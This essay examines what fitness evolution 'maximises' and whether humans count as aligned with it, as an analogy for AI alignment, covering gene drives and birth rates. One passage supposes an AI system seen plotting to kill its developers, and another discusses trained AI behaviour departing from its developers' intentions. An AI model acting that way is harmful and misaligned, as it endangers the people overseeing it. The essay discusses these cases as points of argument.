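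### Whether organisms act as maximisers

Grafen, West and Gardner defend the claim about organisms. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, says that selection leads organisms to appear as if their purpose were to maximise fitness. They need not fully succeed, so a badly adapted animal is not a counterexample. According to Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, the organism must have full control over the quantity being maximised, and selection must favour genes that increase it. Offspring number fails the first condition because it includes offspring that an animal has only because its neighbours helped.

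Wild and West use the idea to explain why young animals leave home. An animal that leaves its birthplace risks dying on the way, so staying would be better for its own survival. But leaving frees a place that its relatives are competing for. Wild and West's formula implies that, in a population where all the others stay, selection favours a slight tendency to leave if relatedness within the group is greater than the risk of death. With a relatedness of 0.4, for example, selection would favour this tendency even if leaving carried a 30% chance of dying.

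The main weakness of the claim is that it depends on fitness effects being additive. Each offspring can be credited to the animal that caused it only if an animal's reproduction can be divided into parts, each due to one individual. *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts this criticism and quotes Grafen's own admission that how to define inclusive fitness without additivity "has not been settled". In the pairs above, the bonus of 0.25 exists only because both partners help, and Hamilton's definition doesn't determine which of them should get the credit.

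In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) used a model that allows complicated interactions. Its population lives on infinitely many islands, each with the same number of adults, and some offspring migrate. They asked which behaviour would persist because no rare mutant could invade, and whether animals with that behaviour would appear to be maximising something. They found no simple quantity that such animals would, in general, appear to maximise. In their model, selection maximises a mutant gene's capacity to spread when rare, which depends on the gene's copies over many generations and is not a property of one animal.

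They did find a quantity that individuals act as if they were maximising when selection is weak, meaning that the alternatives differ only slightly in their effects on fitness. It is a weighted combination of an individual's own payoff, the payoff to the group if everyone behaved as that individual does, and how much better the individual does than its neighbours. This is more complicated than adding up relatives' offspring, because an animal that competes with its neighbours for breeding places may gain from their failure even if they are relatives.

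Samuel Levin and Grafen replied in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* that general models of this kind had used the wrong expression for inclusive fitness. They argue that organisms do maximise inclusive fitness when the right expression is used, provided that behaviours can mix probabilistically, so that an animal may help on some occasions and not on others.

The pairs example shows why assuming small changes is useful. Suppose every animal helps with the same probability h, and a mutation raises h by one percentage point. When two relatives both carry the mutation, their extra acts of help coincide only once in 10,000 encounters, so the bonus for coinciding is negligible. For each extra act, the animal then loses 1 − 0.25h and its partner gains 2 + 0.25h. Weighting the partner's gain by 0.4 and subtracting the animal's loss leaves −0.2 + 0.35h, which is positive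 if h is above about 57%.

The population still ends up in one of two states, with everyone helping or nobody helping. In either state, no animal can raise its inclusive fitness by changing its own behaviour, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. "Maximising" can only mean here that each animal does the best it can given what the others do. The population may be stuck in the state where everyone has fewer offspring.

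Defenders of the view that selection maximises inclusive fitness now concede much of the mathematical criticism. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that other measures, such as offspring number, predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) likewise finds that the method that follows each recipient's own offspring is more general. It adds that inclusive fitness may be more intuitive because it assigns every consequence to the actor that caused it. Levin and Grafen defend inclusive fitness on practical grounds, because they think biologists could hardly study social behaviour without it. An approximation can be good enough to explain why animals feed their sisters' young, but it is a weaker basis for saying that evolution had one exact objective.

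### Changing the definition

Fromhage and Jennions think organisms do have a maximand but Hamilton defined it wrongly. They object to excluding the offspring an animal has because of others' help from its fitness. Suppose one member of each pair breeds and has 2 offspring, which survive only if the other member helps. If we exclude those offspring, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2r. An animal that could choose either role should then always prefer to help, which is absurd.

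Wild and West reply that Hamilton's method does not require this. They subtract the effects of neighbours only where they differ from the population average, because animals with an unusual gene tend to have neighbours with the same gene. The ordinary help that every breeder receives is still counted. An animal that switches from breeding to helping then loses 2 offspring and gains 2r, so it does better to breed unless its partner is genetically identical. This reading matters for scoring humans, since no parent raises children entirely without help.

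Fromhage and Jennions themselves propose using the folk definition, which counts all of an animal's offspring. They base this on a conflict of interest within the genome. A gene can spread by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm, even if this means the animal makes fewer sperm. Other genes lose out, so selection favours any of them that suppress that gene. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared the result to a "parliament of genes". Fromhage and Jennions argue that, in the long run, organisms should therefore serve the interest that most of their genes share. To measure this interest, they imagine a rare gene that is almost never active and count the copies of it that exist because of the organism.

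Fromhage and Jennions make the gene inactive because relatives who share an active gene tend to act the same way at the same time. Suppose that helping gives the helper 1 fewer offspring and a relative 3 more, with r at 0.4, but that each partner loses 1 if both help, because they get in each other's way. A rare allele that always causes helping changes its carriers' average number of offspring by −1 + 0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, so it dies out. A gene that only occasionally causes helping would almost never meet a partner who was also helping, so it gains −1 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.2 each time and spreads. Fromhage and Jennions expect evolution across many genes to match the result for the occasionally active gene. They also discuss genes whose spread works against this, but acknowledge that they do so because theoretical models contain such genes, not because anyone has found them in nature.

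Counting all of an animal's offspring brings back the double counting described earlier. To avoid it, Fromhage and Jennions compare an animal's score with the score it would have had if it alone had behaved differently. Wild and West show that, in their example of animals leaving home, this correction removes exactly what the folk definition had added and gives the ordinary inclusive fitness effect. They also object that the folk measure includes help from others, which the animal does not control. They argue that rarely active genes do not avoid the problem, because a gene that is rare in the whole population may be common among neighbours. When effects are additive, the two approaches therefore make the same predictions and differ only in how they count offspring. The substantive disagreement is about cases where effects interact, in which Wild and West doubt that the corrected folk measure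 would always give the right answer.

### Whether fitness is a target or a measure

All these positions treat fitness as something that selection increases, at least approximately. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that even this wording is misleading. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

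Sotala's example is a moth breeder who likes light colours. Of 100 moths, 36 are light, 48 are intermediate and 16 are dark, so the allele for lightness makes up 60% of the copies. The breeder lets all the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones reproduce. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light allele's share rises to 67.5%. On average, each original light allele has left 45 copies, and each dark allele 32.5. These figures are the alleles' fitnesses, but the breeder was aiming for light moths, not high fitness. Whatever trait anyone selects will have the highest fitness by definition. Sotala adds that the calculation is the same if birds do the selecting.

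In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Light peppered moths were common in England until factory soot made dark ones harder for birds to see, and the light ones became common again when the air cleared. Some bacteria produce a poison and its antidote. Once they have killed their competitors, making the poison wastes energy, so strains that make only the antidote take over. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which makes the poison useful again. Sotala concludes that selection gave humans many separate desires, including for sex, for children and for caring for them, and that we should compare people's behaviour with those desires and not with fitness.

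A commenter on Sotala's post accepts that calling fitness the objective is sloppy but denies that the breeder and the birds are equivalent. The breeder could choose a colour at random and then ensure that moths of that colour had the most young. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in surroundings that already exist. When soot reverses which colour is favoured, the favoured colour is still the one that helps moths survive and reproduce. The commenter therefore thinks it reasonable to say that selection optimises survival and reproduction.

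The Price equation partly supports both Sotala and the commenter. The trait in it can be anything, and which trait covaries positively with fitness depends on the surroundings, as Sotala stresses. But fitness appears in the equation whatever the trait is, which is the constancy the commenter has in mind. Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "fitness". *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes fitness as a description of how traits spread from fitness as the purpose that explains why an organism's parts work together. Sotala's moths illustrate the first meaning. They do not refute Grafen, West and Gardner, who are trying to explain why eyes, wings and instincts all seem designed for the same end.

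The commenter also argues that the comparison with AI never depended on a fixed target. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trains against copies of itself, a tactic may win at first and then stop working once its opponents learn to counter it. Training always rewards winning, but the tactics it rewards change over time. The analogy depends instead on evolution having given humans drives that used to lead to surviving children, and on people still having those drives in surroundings where they lead to fewer.

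Sotala accepts that version of the argument and agrees that an AI system's trained behaviour might also stop producing the intended result in new circumstances, but rejects a stronger version, in which humans were selected for one thing and now do something completely unrelated, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart just as far from what its developers trained. Sotala also doubts the comparison with Go, because the bacteria are selected first for making a poison and then for not making it, as if a program were rewarded for winning and later for losing. The commenter's distinction applies here too, because making the poison is a tactic, and a strain that stops making it at the right time leaves more descendants.

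## Whose success to count: gene, organism, group or species

Suppose a couple have two children who both grow up. A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* puts the world average at 2.3 children per woman. The couple's genes are as numerous as before, but their share of all human genes has fallen by about 13%, since 2 / 2.3 is 0.87. Whether the couple did well by evolution's standard depends on which measure we use. It also depends on the bearer, the entity whose success we count, because the couple, one of their alleles and the human species can succeed to different degrees. Unless we specify both the measure and the bearer, the claim that humans are or are not aligned with evolution has no definite meaning.

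### One name for several measures

The phrase "inclusive genetic fitness" obscures whether the fitness belongs to a gene or an organism. Inclusive fitness is a property of an organism, whereas an allele has a frequency. Yudkowsky points out in *Evolving to Extinction* that an individual cannot evolve, because it keeps the genes it was born with. Only the population's gene pool changes from one generation to the next.

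Forum writers use "inclusive genetic fitness" to mean different things. One comment under Cannell's post says that donating sperm or eggs would score highly on it, which makes it a score for a person. Another raises the possibility of defining it by "literal DNA molecules", so that a future of uploaded minds would score zero. Cannell describes evolution's objective as something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans, which is closer to a score for the species.

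The choice of whose success to count often makes little difference. If every allele in an animal has the same one-half chance of reaching each offspring, whatever gives the animal more offspring gives all its alleles more copies. The measures give different results when an allele gains copies at the expense of the rest of the population or of the other genes in the same body.

### An allele that spreads while its species shrinks

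TekhneMakre's harmful gene, from the first section, gains at the population's expense. Suppose that each animal carries one copy of the gene and that the population exactly replaces itself when the harmful allele is absent. Carriers of the harmful allele leave 1.05 times as many offspring as non-carriers. Every animal's number of offspring, carrier or not, is also multiplied by 1 − 0.1p, where p is the allele's share of the gene copies.

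Like the hard winter in the wolf example, the shared harm cancels out of the allele's share in the next generation:

p′ = 1.05p / (1 + 0.05p)

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore grows by 5% every generation. Going from 1% to 99% means raising that ratio from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 188 generations. Meanwhile the size of the population is multiplied each generation by

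(1 + 0.05p) × (1 − 0.1p)

This is below 1 whenever the allele is present. When everyone carries the allele, it is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so the population shrinks by 5.5% a generation.

| Generation | Allele's share | Population | Copies of the allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 92 | 47% | about 520,000 | about 245,000 |
| 188 | 99% | about 5,800 | about 5,800 |

For the first 92 generations, the allele succeeds on both scales. Carriers then stop replacing themselves, because 1.05 × (1 − 0.1p) drops below 1 once p passes 48%. By generation 188 the allele has almost completely taken over the population, but fewer copies of it exist than at the start.

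An organism's inclusive fitness doesn't reflect the damage either. The harm each carrier does is spread over a million animals whose average relatedness to the carrier is practically zero, so Hamilton's method gives that harm almost no weight and counts the 5% advantage in full.

TekhneMakre's helpful gene does the reverse. If its carriers leave 1/1.05 times as many offspring as non-carriers, and everyone's output is multiplied by 1 + 0.1p, where p is the fraction of animals carrying the gene, a population made up entirely of carriers would grow by 4.8% a generation. The gene would still fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 188 generations.

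One reader in the same thread objects that relative share cannot be the right measure. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten but was present in all ten would have a perfect score, and if the species died out the score would be undefined. Another participant replies that calling extinction a failure applies a human standard to a process that has none. A third suggests settling the matter by showing that the helpful gene would become common. The arithmetic shows the opposite, so relative share better describes what selection within a population favours. Total number is still a legitimate measure of how well the species is doing.

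The example assumes that every lost offspring would have survived. In a species that produces many more young than its habitat can feed, the allele might spread through the whole population while barely reducing its size, because the young it prevents would have starved anyway.

### Genes that gain at their own carriers' expense

Some genes can spread despite harming the animals that carry them. Biologists call them selfish genetic elements, which Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, define as stretches of DNA that improve their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers. Segregation distorters, one group of these elements, get into more than half of their carrier's offspring.

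The best-known example is the t haplotype of house mice, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* explains that a male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the block, but the block produces a poison that cripples sperm tails and an antidote that protects only the sperm carrying it. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports laboratory crosses in which 89.7% of 175 pups inherited the block from carrier fathers, while 51.8% of 203 inherited it from carrier mothers. The rate for mothers is consistent with an even chance.

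The block harms the mice. Most versions of it carry mutations that kill an embryo that inherits the same version from both parents, and none of the pups in those crosses had two copies. If fathers pass the block to 90% of embryos and mothers to 50%, two mates carrying the same lethal version would lose 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of their embryos.

These two effects pull the block's frequency in opposite directions. If there were no others, and mice mated at random, the share of adults carrying the block would settle at

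1 − √(1/m − 1)

where m is the rate of transmission by males. For m = 0.9 this is two-thirds. But Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that between 0% and about 30% of mice in a population carry it, so something else must be holding it back. One candidate is females mating with several males, which the study of polyandry links to the block's decline in a wild population. A carrier male has disabled half of his own sperm, so he is likely to lose out when they compete with another male's.

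#### Distorters that change the sex ratio

Distorters on sex chromosomes can endanger a whole population. If a father's X chromosome disables the sperm that carry his Y, he has only daughters, and the distorter spreads as males become scarce. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* reproduces a model of Hamilton's in which a distorter with 100% transmission drives the population extinct after a brief expansion. Laboratory fruit fly colonies have collapsed this way. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* also cites a wild population of the fly *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State that crashed when an X distorter left it with only females.

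*Evolving to Extinction* makes the same point with a mouse distorter that produces only sons. This distorter is different from the t haplotype, which lies on a non-sex chromosome.

#### Engineered gene drives

Researchers now build such elements to control malaria. A gene drive of this kind cuts the matching chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into it. An animal that inherited one copy therefore passes the drive to nearly all its offspring. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) targeted a gene that malaria mosquitoes need for female development. Females with two copies of the drive cannot bite or lay eggs, but males with the drive are unaffected. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* reports that the drive reached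 a frequency of 100% in caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed. The drive achieved the highest possible relative share, even though every mosquito's line died out.

Earlier drives had failed because the mosquitoes evolved resistance. Cutting a chromosome sometimes leaves a small mutation that the drive no longer recognises. If the mutated gene still works, females that carry it stay fertile and their descendants take over. *CRISPR technologies for the control and study of malaria-transmitting anopheline mosquitoes* describes one drive that reached up to 97% frequency before resistant alleles displaced it. The gene that Kyrou and colleagues chose tolerates very few changes, so working resistant versions are rare. But a cage holds far fewer mosquitoes than a region of Africa. Morianou, Phillimore and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering resilient gene drives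 for sustainable malaria control*, say that the likelihood of resistance in natural populations is still poorly defined.

Behaviour may also evolve in response to a gene drive. *Gene-drive-mediated extinction is thwarted by evolution of sib mating* (Bull, Remien and Krone, 2019) models a population that escapes extinction because siblings evolve to mate with each other, which gives the drive fewer unaffected chromosomes to convert.

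#### The response of the other genes

Resistance also evolves against natural distorters. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called Dox can make more than 80% of a male's offspring female. This rarely happens because another gene, Nmy, suppresses Dox. Presgraves and colleagues explain that Nmy is a rearranged copy of Dox and produces small RNA molecules that match Dox and silence it.

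This is the conflict behind Leigh's "parliament of genes", from the last section. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled it and found that the more a selfish element harms individuals, the more likely its suppression is to evolve and the faster the suppression spreads. Selection also favoured more harmful selfish elements, which made them more likely to be suppressed. They conclude that genetic conflict will often have a negligible effect on the organism as a whole. If so, it is usually reasonable to count the organism's success, even though alleles are what change in frequency.

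The t haplotype is an awkward case for this view. It has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, and Presgraves and colleagues list no established suppressor despite ample opportunity for one to evolve. *Ancient gene drives* treats such persistence as a paradox, because a distorter should normally either take over or lose its advantage.

### Selection between groups

Cannell replies to TekhneMakre that selection acts on species as well as on genes, because species also vary and leave different numbers of descendants. A harmful gene that spreads too successfully may drive its species extinct, and itself along with it. Cannell thinks this creates selection pressure for defences against such genes, and he cites the defences that genomes have against viruses and other selfish DNA. He adds that a species consists of many local populations with limited contact, which slows the spread of harmful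 genes.

Selection between groups can outweigh selection within them. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals each, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Each animal has 1 offspring plus a bonus equal to the share of helpers in its group, but helpers have 0.1 fewer.

| Group | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Group's total offspring | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
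| 80 helpers | 1.7 | 1.8 | 172 | 80% → 79.1% |
| 20 helpers | 1.1 | 1.2 | 118 | 20% → 18.6% |
| Both together | | | 290 | 50% → 54.5% |

Helpers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more helpers grows faster. The Price equation can separate these effects. Selection between the groups adds 5.6 percentage points to the helpers' overall share, and selection within them removes 1.1.

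The result depends on how much the groups differ. With 55 helpers in one group and 45 in the other, selection between groups adds 0.16 of a point, selection within them removes 1.71, and helping declines. Hamilton's rule gives the same result in both cases. The benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.1, so helping spreads only if relatedness is above 0.1. If we count the helper as one of the recipients, relatedness within groups is 0.36 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. In examples like this one, group selection and kin selection are two ways of calculating the same change.

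The groups must also keep differing. If these two groups never mix or divide, the faster-growing one will come to make up nearly the whole population, and helpers will keep declining inside it. *The Meaning of Death*, a review of cell suicide in parasites, states the usual view among biologists that selection adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperation. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins* found 33 passages on the controversy in undergraduate textbooks; 67% did not support selection at several levels, and 9% fully supported it.

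There are few measurements in animals. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* examined aggressive mating by male water striders, insects found on the surface of ponds and streams. A male's fitness rose with his own aggression (a standardised effect of 0.393) and fell with the average aggression in his pool (−0.485), so moderately aggressive males did best. The analysis had only about 30 data points, and the effect of a male's own aggression barely reached statistical significance. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* used 19 years of records on a wild mammal and also found selection at both the individual and group levels. But it did not show that the population had evolved in response, and it notes that establishing causes would require experiments.

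Group selection is easier to see where groups are well isolated from one another. Viruses that multiply fastest inside a host displace slower ones, but they may not reach another host if they kill the first too soon. An animal's body is an even better example because it is a group of cells that reproduces as one unit. It has strong mechanisms that stop any cell lineage from multiplying independently, and cancer occurs when they fail.

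### Selection between species

TekhneMakre does not deny that species compete, but argues that "the vast vast majority" of selection's power comes from genes changing their share within a gene pool. The numbers support this, since a population of a million animals provides a million tests of its genes every generation, while a species can go extinct only once. The harmful allele above took over in 188 generations, which is less than 4,000 years at 20 years a generation, and species usually last far longer than that.

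Cannell's evidence about genetic defences is also weaker than it looks. Nmy, one of these defences, can spread because males who carry it have more sons when sons are scarce, even if no distorter has ever driven a species extinct. Scott and West's results likewise come from selection on the other genes in the bodies that carry a distorter.

Selection between species may still explain which traits are common across the living world. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists traits that biologists suspect are favoured within a species but raise its risk of extinction, including large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. When such a trait drives the species extinct, biologists call it evolutionary suicide. This happens in a wide range of ecological models, though *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild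 predation systems* notes that field and laboratory researchers have paid it little attention. Species selection can remove lineages in which harmful traits have taken over, but it has much less power to stop those traits from spreading or to build anything as intricate as an eye.

TekhneMakre also objects that misalignment becomes impossible by definition if we run a search, look at its most extreme result and then declare that the search was for that result all along. A commenter replies that selection between species is not new, since the ancestors of mammals, for example, left more descendant species than their contemporaries did. This is a fair reply to the charge that Cannell made up a measure to suit humans, but it doesn't show that the measure describes how human brains evolved, which happened mostly within populations.

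### How much each organism counts

After settling on a bearer and a scale, one must still choose how much weight to give each thing in the total. In the example of the two groups, the share of helpers rises from 50% to 54.5% if every animal counts equally, but the average share across groups falls from 50% to 48.9% if every group counts equally. The births are the same in both cases, so whether selection seems to favour helping depends on the weighting.

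Sons and daughters pose the same problem. *Evolving to Extinction* compares a population in which each mother has two sons and two daughters with one in which each has one son and three daughters. The second population has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren, but a mother in it would have more grandchildren if she had only sons. Each daughter has 4 children and, with three females for every male, each son has 12. An ordinary mother therefore has 3 × 4 + 12 = 24 grandchildren, while a rare mother of four sons has 48. Counting every child equally would miss this difference, since both mothers have four. Selection therefore pushes the population back towards equal investment in sons and daughters, even though this slows its growth. Yudkowsky takes the nearly equal numbers of boys and girls in maternity wards as a sign that individual selection greatly outweighs group selection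 in humans.

A commenter under Cannell's post proposes a different weighting, by body mass, on which only cattle are more successful than humans. A count of individuals would put many insects far ahead of both. Counting a son three times as much as a daughter is justified because it predicts which alleles will become more common, but nothing in the theory of selection implies that a kilogram of cow should count as much as a kilogram of ant. Someone may still choose body mass as a standard of success because it indicates how much of the world's resources a species has captured, but it doesn't show what selection favours.

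The harmful allele shows how far the verdicts diverge. The table below scores it at generation 188 in the invented population of a million.

| Measure | Bearer | What counts as success | Result for the harmful allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allele frequency | Gene | A larger share of the gene pool | Success: 1% has become 99% |
| Number of copies | Gene | More copies than before | Failure: 10,000 have become about 5,800 |
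| Relative fitness | Organism | More offspring than others in the population | Success: carriers still outdo non-carriers by 5% |
| Inclusive fitness | Organism | More offspring caused, weighted by relatedness | Success: the harm falls on non-relatives and hardly counts |
| Group output | Group | More offspring than other groups | Failure: groups with more carriers produce fewer offspring |
| Population size | Species | More living members | Failure: down by more than 99% |
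| Total body mass | Species | More living tissue | Failure, unless the survivors are vastly larger |
| Descendant species | Species | More species descended from it | Undecided, but failure if the decline continues |

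## Judging humans by their results and by their motives

People, unlike alleles, have motives as well as results, and the two need to be assessed separately. Someone may leave no children because they died early or because they decided not to have any. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between Cannell and TekhneMakre, Cannell insists that the reason makes no difference. That is true of results, but TekhneMakre is asking about motives, for which it matters whether the person would have had more children if they had tried.

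### The case that humans are a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell takes evolution's measure of success to be roughly the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He sets the expected score for a typical great ape species at 1, and says humans score over 10,000 times as much.

Cannell then asks what failure would have looked like. As brains became more powerful, a species might have grown too intelligent to bother reproducing and died out. If this had happened often, archaeologists should have found the remains. He imagines ruined elephant cities and intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished, but knows of no such remains.

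In the dialogue, Cannell puts the argument in symbols, where E(W) is how well a state of the world W scores on evolution's measure and B(W) is how well it scores by what human brains want. For about 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world to raise B. E has still risen enormously, so any mismatch between B and E cannot have lowered E much. He thinks it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, because in many species most individuals never reproduce and selection depends on some doing worse than others.

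Cannell's ratio of 10,000 humans to each member of a typical great ape species is about right. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* puts the 2026 human population at 8.3 billion, so the claim holds if such a species has fewer than 830,000 members. Conservationists' estimates are rough, but chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all fall well below that number. Humans caused part of the gap by hunting apes and clearing their forests. If a typical ape species would otherwise have 5 million members, the ratio would drop to about 1,700, which is still very large.

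Cannell counts only extinction or near-extinction as failure, and would call even a future population of a few million people a partial success. By that test, chimpanzees are a success too. The test measures only whether a species survives, so it cannot distinguish a creature that seeks descendants from one that has them as a by-product of seeking food, sex and company.

One participant in the thread guesses that humanity will end up with about 1% of the descendants it could have had, and regards this as failure. Cannell replies that nobody calls the world's richest people failures at being wealthy just because they have $100 billion and the maximum might be $100 trillion. The comparison works for results, but a $100 billion fortune doesn't show that its owner wanted money above all else.

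In a related objection, TekhneMakre argues that population growth is weak evidence of what a species wants. Technology gives people power whatever their aims, and so far more power has also meant more people. A species that cared only about building cathedrals would still need farms, medicine and many builders, so its population would grow too.

### Survivorship and future catastrophe

Cannell acknowledges that human survival is poor evidence that intelligence rarely leads to extinction. Even if it usually did, anyone able to ask the question would belong to a species that had survived. He therefore turns to the absence of ruins from other species.

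The lack of ruins from earlier civilisations is not much evidence either about how often intelligent species die out. Suppose that a fraction f of all species that reach human-like intelligence stop reproducing and die out. If n such species existed before humans, the chance that none of them failed is (1 − f)ⁿ. With ten earlier species and f at one-half, that chance is about one in a thousand, so ten civilisations that all kept reproducing would be strong evidence that f is low. But nobody has found any earlier civilisation. If n is zero, the expression equals 1 whatever f is, so the lack of ruins is no evidence about f.

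Cannell nearly concedes this in the comments. He lists three possible explanations for the missing ruins: such failures are rare, intelligence is rare, or intelligent species soon move beyond biology, so that the first to appear is also the last. He favours a mixture of the second and third, neither of which requires failure to be rare.

Critics also object that Cannell assumes no catastrophe lies ahead. If people soon wipe themselves out, or replace their DNA with something else, today's population of eight billion may be a brief peak before the score falls to zero. Cannell replies that his opponents are reasoning in a circle, because they predict doom, conclude from the prediction that evolution failed to align humans, and then use that failure as a reason to predict doom. He is right that a forecast of extinction cannot lower the score humans have already achieved.

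However, Cannell's rule that only past observations count as evidence excludes less than he suggests. A reader asks him to imagine an AI system whose developers are still alive but can see it plotting to kill them, and Cannell agrees that what they see is evidence. TekhneMakre applies the same reasoning to people, whose present intentions we can also observe, and says that he and others hope to end the era in which DNA copies increase. This is a real observation, but about a small group. Another participant, who reports similar views among his acquaintances, admits that they may not represent humanity, and Cannell gives such opinions no more weight than what people in 1900 thought about 2023.

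Cannell's score therefore covers only human history so far, and he accepts that evolution's success may not last forever. A commenter raises the open question of whether human drives would produce many descendants under almost any conditions, or only under conditions similar to those in which they evolved. Birth rates offer some evidence on this question.

### Birth rates today

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she had children at the current rate for women of that age. A population eventually stops growing or shrinking if this rate stays at the replacement level, which is slightly above two because more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children.

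World fertility was above five births per woman in the 1960s, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 now. UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking* (2024) reports that more than half of countries and areas have fertility below 2.1, the usual replacement level. More than two-thirds of people live in these places.

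Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that the global fertility rate has probably fallen below replacement for the first time. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their figures. The UN projected a rate of 2.23 for 2026, but the two economists used more recent birth registrations and estimated at most 2.19. They put the world's replacement level at 2.20, since mortality and sex ratios vary between countries. They admit that a gap of 0.01 is within measurement error, and put more weight on the trend. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, adds that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

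The table shows what some recent national fertility rates would mean if they lasted. The final column is each rate divided by a replacement level of 2.1, with no adjustment for migration.

| Country | Year | Births per woman | Size of next generation relative to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2025 | 0.87 | 41% |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 | 41% |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 | 48% |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 | 64% |
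| Tunisia | 2024 | 1.45 | 69% |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 | 72% |

At Thailand's fertility rate, today's generation would have about 7% as many great-grandchildren as it has members. World population is still growing by 0.83% a year because large generations are now of childbearing age and older people are living longer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slow decline.

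None of this reverses Cannell's count. A species that spreads into new territory and then stops growing has not failed. But growth usually stops because food or space runs out, and shortage is a poor explanation here. Singapore is one of the most prosperous countries in Asia and has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, yet its fertility rate is below the 1.24 of a decade ago. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, suggests that theories of human fertility face no bigger challenge than explaining why births fell so far while living standards rose so much.

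A commenter under Cannell's essay expects the problem to solve itself because groups with few children will disappear and groups with many, such as people in Africa and Muslim countries or the Amish, will replace them. The figures for Iran and Tunisia show that this is too simple. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper, which finds the decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Their model covers 236 countries and territories, of which 219 have a downward country-specific trend, and none of these trends is levelling off. The economists only conjecture about the cause, suggesting that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have none.

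### Whether small families pay off later

Low fertility does not prove that people are leaving fewer descendants than they could. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that a creature that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Parents have limited resources, so two well-fed children may leave more descendants than eight hungry ones. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of such a trade-off in church records of three generations in 18th- and 19th-century Finland. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* found that Finnish mothers were still unlikely to end up without surviving offspring after families became smaller.

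Evolutionary researchers have proposed two accounts of why modern families are small. In the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's account, people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance family size against them, because wealth and status used to lead to more surviving children. Now that nearly all children survive, the same striving leaves people with fewer descendants. In the rival account, a small family has more descendants than a larger, poorer one after several generations, because its children are richer and better educated and pass on these advantages.

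If a couple has four children who have an average of 1.8 children each, the couple has 7.2 grandchildren. A couple with two children can match that only if those children have an average of 3.6 each.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the two accounts in Sweden. They took 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced all their registered descendants to the end of 2009. They knew the size and social position of the family each person came from. For each person and the next two generations, they compared school marks, university entry, income, survival, marriage and number of children.

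Coming from a small family brought clear social advantages. People from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantage was larger in well-off families and lasted, in weaker form, at least to the parents' great-grandchildren. But those later descendants were no more likely to survive or marry and did not have more children.

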